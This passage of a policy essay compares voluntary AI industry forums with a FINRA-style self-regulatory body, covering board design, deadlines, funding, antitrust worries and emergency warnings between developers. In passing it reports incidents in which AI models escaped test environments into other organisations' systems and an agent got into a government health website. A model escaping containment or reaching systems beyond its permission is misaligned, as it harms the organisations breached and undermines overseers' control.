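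Forums still have to decide who takes charge once a warning arrives, because labels do not settle this. The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025), which advises on cyber risks to the financial system, recommends that organisations agree on the scope, membership and roles of a collective response before they need it, and keep testing the arrangement.

### Whose job is an AI emergency?

The Frontier Model Forum's brief distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is the ongoing exchange of knowledge to prevent harm. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a public authority after a defined event, usually because the law requires it. Incident response is the urgent work of containing an incident and recovering from it.

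The Forum does the first of these. It told a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in May that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting" (Frontier Model Forum). Its brief leaves the response mainly to the affected developer's own engineers, lawyers and security staff, with help from consultants and, in serious cases, government agencies or sector bodies. The brief gives other developers no particular role.

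Keeping the activities apart has benefits. If a warning to rivals also started the clock for a legal report, a company's lawyers would probably want to delay the warning. The brief also argues that reporting deadlines should leave time for proper analysis, whereas a useful warning may have to go out before anyone knows the cause. GIFCT lets members exchange unconfirmed information long before the board declares anything. But separation also means that when several developers have the same weakness, each may respond competently to its own incident while nobody makes sure the others have checked for that weakness.

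The mid-2026 incidents, in which models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, tested this arrangement. There is no public evidence of a joint response through the Frontier Model Forum. Its *FMF Information Sharing* page listed three updates by June: the original agreement, the February progress report and the May brief. That list is weak evidence that there was no joint response, because it predates most of the incidents. The members may also have warned each other privately, which is the channel's purpose, and outsiders could not tell whether a company had learned of the problem from a rival's confidential message or from the news.

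The agreement's published categories did not fit these incidents well. They cover flaws in models and threats to models, but here the flaw was in the test environment and the threat came from the model. The third category, "capabilities of concern", fits best because it includes offensive hacking and autonomous behaviour, and a company could reasonably have shared a warning under it. But a security chief should not have to work out which category an incident belongs to during an emergency, and GIFCT's four conditions were much easier to apply.

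GIFCT's members also had information that was easier to share. The attackers wanted publicity, so their footage was already public, and no platform had to admit a mistake to circulate a hash of it. A developer whose model has broken into another company's network holds information that could embarrass it, interest prosecutors and help its rivals. Clear conditions for when to warn other members would still help, because a company that follows a rule that applies to everyone admits less than one that volunteers a warning. In its first warning, the company could say only that a test environment it had believed was closed had a route to the internet, and that the others should check theirs that night. It would not need to name the victim, describe the model's abilities or explain the cause.

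## Would a self-regulatory organisation respond faster than a voluntary forum?

A voluntary forum can write a rule about when developers should warn each other, but it can't make them follow it. A self-regulatory organisation can enforce such a rule if the law requires companies to join and makes the organisation's rules binding. Most proposals for one in AI follow the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates American brokerage firms under a government supervisor. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a similar body without a government supervisor, but several of the reasons to expect FINRA's model to be fast depend on that supervisor.

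### How FINRA works

FINRA's members are broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or on their own account. FINRA writes rules for them, checks that they comply and penalises those that don't. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, explains that Congress has used the same model for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. In each case companies have to belong, the industry pays, and a federal agency can direct or veto what the private body does. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA. A firm that disputes a penalty can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

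Congress increased the SEC's power over the industry's self-regulators in 1975 because there were gaps between what those bodies did and what the market needed, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank. More of the stock exchanges' rules and disciplinary decisions then needed federal approval or review, and the SEC gained more power to alter the private bodies' rules, write its own and enforce the law directly. FINRA therefore inherited a system in which private rule-makers had already lost much of their independence.

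FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. A public governor can't have a material business relationship with a member firm, while an industry governor must have a current or recent connection with one. If all 22 vote and a simple majority is enough, the public governors can pass a rule without any industry votes, while the industry governors need at least two public votes. No firm has a veto, so a firm gains little by holding out.

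Supporters of a self-regulatory organisation for AI expect it to be quick because it would have money and expertise. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* argues that members' fees could pay for evaluators and test equipment without waiting for Congress to appropriate money each year. The body could then update its benchmarks as the technology changed, and the government would still decide what became binding. Thomas adds that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year, which Congress does not let agencies pay. He accepts that Congress could give an agency the same freedom over pay and procedure, but notes that it never has. These are good reasons to expect the organisation to draft faster than an agency. But Thomas gives no figures for how long FINRA takes to change a rule, and a voluntary forum can also hire expensive engineers.

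### How the plan lost its supervisor

In June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal regulation of frontier AI. Google's used the name "FARO" and followed FINRA's structure. On July 14 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published an essay calling for a Frontier AI Standards Body, which the industry would fund and the federal government would supervise. He told Axios he wanted it running by the end of the year. Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August and now chairs DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

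Under his proposal, developers would submit their models for review up to thirty days before release. The new body would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Developers would take part voluntarily at first, but once the process had proved effective, they would have to go through it to release a model in the United States.

A thirty-day review is a substantial delay at the industry's pace, but it would not necessarily create a long queue. Epoch AI's count implies about 1.2 large models a month, so if every review took the full thirty days, the body would be reviewing one or two models at a time on average. Even if developers now release models twice as often, a few teams of testers could keep up, unless several companies released models in the same week.

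Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan for a regulator that would be modelled on FINRA and report to the SEC. The plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, got as far as a draft executive order and then stalled. 李 attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who had both questioned the need for new AI regulation. Stan reports that the order failed to win enough support within the administration, which is compatible with 李's account.

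Asianet Newsable reports that the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach an industry consensus before the government became involved. This gave the companies that opposed a regulator something close to a veto, because they could prevent consensus by continuing to disagree, without penalty.

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies began their discussions before Dario Amodei's essay of September 12. On September 24, ten weeks after Hassabis's essay, The Information reported that they intended to go ahead without government oversight. They tentatively called the new body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Without a government supervisor, the body would not be subject to the supervisor's veto, but it would also have no power to bind companies that did not join.

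### What the new authority would do

According to these reports, the authority would have four tasks:

1. support outside organisations that test models before release;
2. set guidelines for how developers report safety and security incidents;
3. define how the developers' existing voluntary commitments should work in practice;
4. set the qualifications for independent auditors.

The planners had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself, or how it would divide that work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the US Commerce Department that already does some testing. Some members of the working group thought that CAISI lacked the resources to examine frontier models thoroughly and that the authority should add tests of its own.

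Membership was just as uncertain. Meta and many developers of open models (those that anyone can download) were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, though the authority's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The authority would write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluating, so if only the three founders voted, they would decide when a competitor's model needed evaluating. Some people in the industry worried that this could create a new barrier to entry and leave open-model developers with little say in the standards.

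The working group looked outside the three companies for leaders. For chief executive it considered Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg were on a list of possible chairs. The group had not yet approached everyone it was considering. A respected outsider could act as the neutral tie-breaker that Farrell and Simcoe recommend. But one possible scientific adviser, Paul Christiano, sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, so he might well fail FINRA's test of independence if the adviser's position carried a vote.

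The companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and by early December they had not announced that it had opened. If it takes as long as the Frontier Model Forum, which issued its first advice on safety practices after a year, its first standards will arrive around the end of 2027. It could be quicker, since the founders have discussed the subject for months and can build on the Forum's documents.

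Meta and Nvidia have accepted some of the same ideas in a different form. Both signed the White House accord of September 29, which has four layers of protection. A developer puts controls on its models, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks again, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports. Infosecurity Magazine reports that President Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) also describes self-policing as one of the accord's terms. Since they signed, Meta and Nvidia seem to object less to audits than to a regulator. If so, they might find the authority's rules on who is qualified to audit the easiest to accept.

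### A design with a supervisor

Thomas wrote his design in July, when a government supervisor still seemed likely. He wants to prevent industry capture, in which the body would serve its members instead of the public, without slowing the body down.

He starts with membership, which would be mandatory for any company with a model trained on at least 10^26 operations, a threshold that only a handful of models on the market exceed. The supervisor would update this threshold, which would otherwise go out of date, and eventually replace it with a test of what models can do. Members could advise on the threshold but not set it, because it determines who pays for compliance and who votes. This should limit capture and save time, since members couldn't delay other business by arguing over which rivals to include. The supervisor could also require a company to join if it had deliberately stayed just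 below the threshold.

Member companies would elect the industry's representatives together instead of each appointing one. Thomas argues that giving every company a seat lets each push for rules that favour it, and makes the board too large once there are enough independent governors to outnumber the companies. He would give each founding developer a seat at first if politics required it, but the law would require elections once membership passed a set number. Setting this rule in law is wise because founders with permanent seats have little reason to vote to give them up, and the founders of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism took years to share their board.

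Independent governors would outnumber the industry's by two or three. On a board of seven independents and five industry governors, for example, the independents could pass a rule alone by simple majority. A new independent governor would need the votes of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the existing independents. This is meant to select people whom companies respect, but it also gives the industry a veto over who regulates it. The two groups would bargain over appointments instead of rules, and delays would do less harm because the rest of the board could keep working. If the industry rejected every strong candidate, however, the board could act quickly but be reluctant to impose strict rules.

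Thomas sees the private board as better protected against political pressure than an independent agency, because the president can remove agency heads at will since the US Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The board's governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board, not the supervisor, could remove one.

The most direct attempt to increase speed is a deadline. Thomas thinks a self-regulatory organisation left alone would write one set of rules that satisfied the law and then stop. He therefore proposes an AI supervisor that combines the powers of two existing ones. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the grid's self-regulator to propose a standard on a given subject, but can do nothing if the response is inadequate. The SEC can rewrite the rules of the bodies it supervises. The AI supervisor could request a rule by a fixed date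 and impose its own if the industry failed to respond adequately.

A supervisor's threat to impose its own rule if the industry misses a deadline works better when the deadline is short. Suppose a testing rule would cost a developer $2 million a month in the industry's version and $3 million in the supervisor's. If the developer blocks the industry's version until a six-month deadline passes, it saves $12 million, then pays an extra $1 million a month under the supervisor's rule. It loses money by blocking only if that rule lasts longer than a year, which is far from certain in AI. With a two-month deadline, it would save $4 million and lose money if the rule lasted longer than four months. A threat that works in finance, where a rule may last for decades, could fail in AI unless the deadline is short.

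The supervisor would also cause some delay. US courts do not let a private body make binding rules without government approval, so every new rule would have to wait for the supervisor. Thomas worries that a politicised supervisor might take over the drafting, so he would require public comment on its requests, reasons for its changes and a right to challenge those changes in court. These protections are sensible, but each adds a step that a voluntary forum does not need.

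Disputes over particular models might move faster under a self-regulatory organisation. In Thomas's design, models have to pass safety tests before use, including internal use by their developer. A developer that contested a finding would first try to settle with the body's staff. If that failed, it could go through a formal hearing and then appeal to the board, the supervisor and a court. The model presumably couldn't be used in the meantime, so the developer would have a strong reason to settle. In a voluntary forum, a developer can benefit from delay because it can release its model while the argument continues.

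To help notice new risks early, each developer would name a safety officer, and the officers would form a committee that could report emerging dangers directly to the board. The body might license officers who sign off on safety tests, which would give them a professional reputation to protect if their employer pressed them to sign. Thomas says that this, like much else in the design, would need a law to work fully. He thinks a new agency to supervise the body could take years to set up, so he would build the supervisor around part of CAISI. The SEC knows self-regulatory organisations well but can't judge whether a model is a biological threat.

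### Keeping industry money away from the rules

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy doubt that a well-chosen board is enough. Two of them advised or led on AI at US government agencies. The Council on Foreign Relations published their proposal, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, on July 23. In it, they compare industry funding to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their products. They also note a concern that public governors can gradually acquire conflicts of interest, even when they outnumber industry governors.

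Their answer is to divide the work into three parts, with separate organisations and separate money.

| Work | Who would do it | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications: what "safe" and "tested" mean | A body independent of the industry | Neutral sources only, with no money from AI companies |
| Infrastructure: shared testing tools | An engineering body such as MLCommons | AI companies |
| Evaluation: testing the models | Public-interest institutions, for example RAND with the Center for Democracy & Technology | Multi-year commitments from AI companies, tied to access to their models |

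Thomas would also separate the staff who write tests from those who check compliance, but keep them in one organisation. He would fund it through a levy on companies that provide computing power. This would reduce any single developer's financial influence and make foreign developers that use American data centres contribute. The levy would not satisfy Nguyen and colleagues' condition for specifications, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell computing power as well as AI.

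Putting specification and testing in separate organisations could slow the work. If testers find that a specification no longer fits the newest models, they have to persuade another organisation to change it. A specification body that can't take industry money may also struggle to hire people at $1 million a year, though the companies could lend engineers to build the shared tools. But separate bodies can work in parallel, and a dispute over a definition need not stop engineers from improving the tools.

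Other parts of the proposal would save time. Testers now negotiate access to each model separately, at the developer's discretion and under a non-disclosure agreement. A multi-year commitment to funding and access, including access to unreleased systems, would remove the need to negotiate for each release. Nguyen and colleagues would also settle in advance who sees which results. The public would get ratings, the developer would get confidential findings, and only cleared officials would get details of dangerous capabilities. People could then send a finding without first arguing about its secrecy, as banks and hospitals do when they label cyber warnings.

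The proposed self-regulatory organisation would certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of one model at one moment. This suits fast-moving technology, because a certificate for a single version loses value as soon as the developer changes the model. But the science of testing frontier models is immature, so the proposal recommends that the organisation say openly that its early results are provisional. The organisation should also have a duty to revise its methods regularly, which few voluntary forums have accepted.

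### A safety body or a cartel?

Cohere, the Canadian developer, has criticised the plan most harshly, and The Straits Times reports that it called the arrangement a cartel. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, wrote that a small group of companies with similar commercial interests should not write the rules for such an important technology while protected by an antitrust waiver.

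The cartel charge against the authority is more convincing for a certificate that customers demand than for a common incident-reporting form, which doesn't raise anyone's prices or limit what anyone can sell. If certification costs $5 million for each model, a company with annual revenue of $50 billion will hardly notice, while one with revenue of $100 million loses 5 per cent of it. Thomas replies that the cost of taking part is tiny compared with that of the computing power a frontier model needs. This is a good answer only if the rules are limited to such models, so the charge depends largely on where the founders set the threshold. Leaving Meta and open-model developers out of the first round would spare them the cost for a while, but the founders might finish the rules before the excluded developers could influence them.

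Cohere's objection to the waiver applies mainly to Anthropic. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations" and wanted the government to mediate or at least enable them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disagreed. Huamani quotes him as welcoming a federal framework with consistent safety requirements but seeing no need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting. Some company representatives still hope for a relationship between the authority and the government. Such a relationship would answer part of the criticism, but only if the agency could change the rules rather than just approve them.

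Competition officials have generally said that existing law leaves room for safety work, without endorsing the authority. In April, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, Omeed Assefi, said he was open to new approaches but would act against unlawful collaboration (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). Mondaq reports that the department may update its guidance and that companies can already submit a defined plan for advance review. It also warns that the government's 2014 statement on sharing cyber-threat information may not cover agreements about the pace of development, output or release dates. A rule requiring models to pass a test before release comes close to an agreement about release dates.

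An outright slowdown would be the hardest to defend. By early October, AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to pursue one, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). The subscribers suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google base their case partly on the fact that Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also objects to private companies controlling safety through agreements with each other. An authority with no supervisor would be more exposed to both complaints than one whose rules a federal agency had approved under a law that protected them.

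Others want public rules instead. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders called for binding rules, and Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. After an OpenAI agent got into a government health website, Australia's government announced on November 10 that it would legislate mandatory protections for frontier AI and create a regulator to enforce them. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains that developers would have to allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly and respond to updated standards. The rules would bind every frontier company operating in Australia, including those that refuse to join a forum. But the announcement did not include a draft law, a starting date or a definition of which models the rules would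 cover.

Governments can also act quickly without new laws. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. Thomas describes this process as improvised and thinks it satisfied neither the developers nor the government. Such action is fast in a particular case, but other developers can't learn from it what they must do next time.

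FINRA's legal position is in dispute. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argues that FINRA exercises real executive power although none of its officers was appointed as the US Constitution requires. The Cato Institute expects similar objections to an AI version, and adds that writing rules, inspecting companies and judging violations raise different constitutional problems, which proposals tend to lump together. A lawsuit could suspend a new body's rules for longer than any dispute among its members would delay them. A purely voluntary authority largely avoids this risk because it exercises no government power.

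### Which advantages need a supervisor?

A voluntary body can copy much of FINRA's organisation, but not the powers that come from the law.

| Possible source of speed | Could a purely voluntary body have it? |
|---|---|
| Specialists on market salaries | Yes |
| Publishing a standard as soon as the board approves it | Yes, and a supervised body could not do this for binding rules |
| A board on which independent members can outvote companies | Yes, but companies that lose a vote can leave |
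| Guaranteed access for testers | Yes, by contract, for as long as the contract lasts |
| A deadline with a penalty for missing it | Only weakly, through fear of future legislation |
| Rules that bind developers who refuse to join | No |
| Legal protection for rules that delay releases | No, beyond what existing law allows |

For guidance, test methods and definitions, the planned authority could therefore be at least as fast as one supervised by an agency. It could also issue a first version and correct it a month later without an agency's permission. The Frontier Model Forum already has this freedom, so to be faster than the Forum, the authority would need more staff, a better voting rule or founders who agree more easily. Agreement may be easier with three founders than with six members.

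The supervisor matters most for duties that require a developer to spend money or time. A voluntary body has to make such a rule mild enough for its members to accept, and they will worry about competitors outside the body who don't have to follow it. When a law binds everyone, a company can support a strict rule without fearing that a rival will ignore it. Drafting may take longer because of the approvals, but uptake should be much faster. Once both were in force, a voluntary standard that took four months to write and that half the developers ignored would protect the public less than a binding one that took eight months and covered them all.

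Emergencies are different because no supervisor can approve a warning within hours, and there is little reason to try. A self-regulatory organisation could require developers to send warnings, which would help with the embarrassing cases that companies now have reason to keep quiet. But it could also punish them for what the warnings revealed, so a security chief may wait for legal advice before sending one. Thomas's preference for settlement over punishment would reduce this danger. A stronger protection would be to keep the warning channel in a separate organisation, such as the Frontier Model Forum, and forbid the enforcers to use the information sent through it.

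Thomas also describes a step between a voluntary body and a full self-regulatory organisation. The president could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government organise industry for national defence, to sponsor a voluntary agreement with protection from antitrust liability. The new body would submit its testing guidelines to CAISI for approval, and federal agencies would buy AI only from companies that followed them. This arrangement needs no new law, so it could begin sooner than a full self-regulatory organisation. However, it would bind only companies that want government contracts, and it would need a president willing to act before the whole industry agrees.
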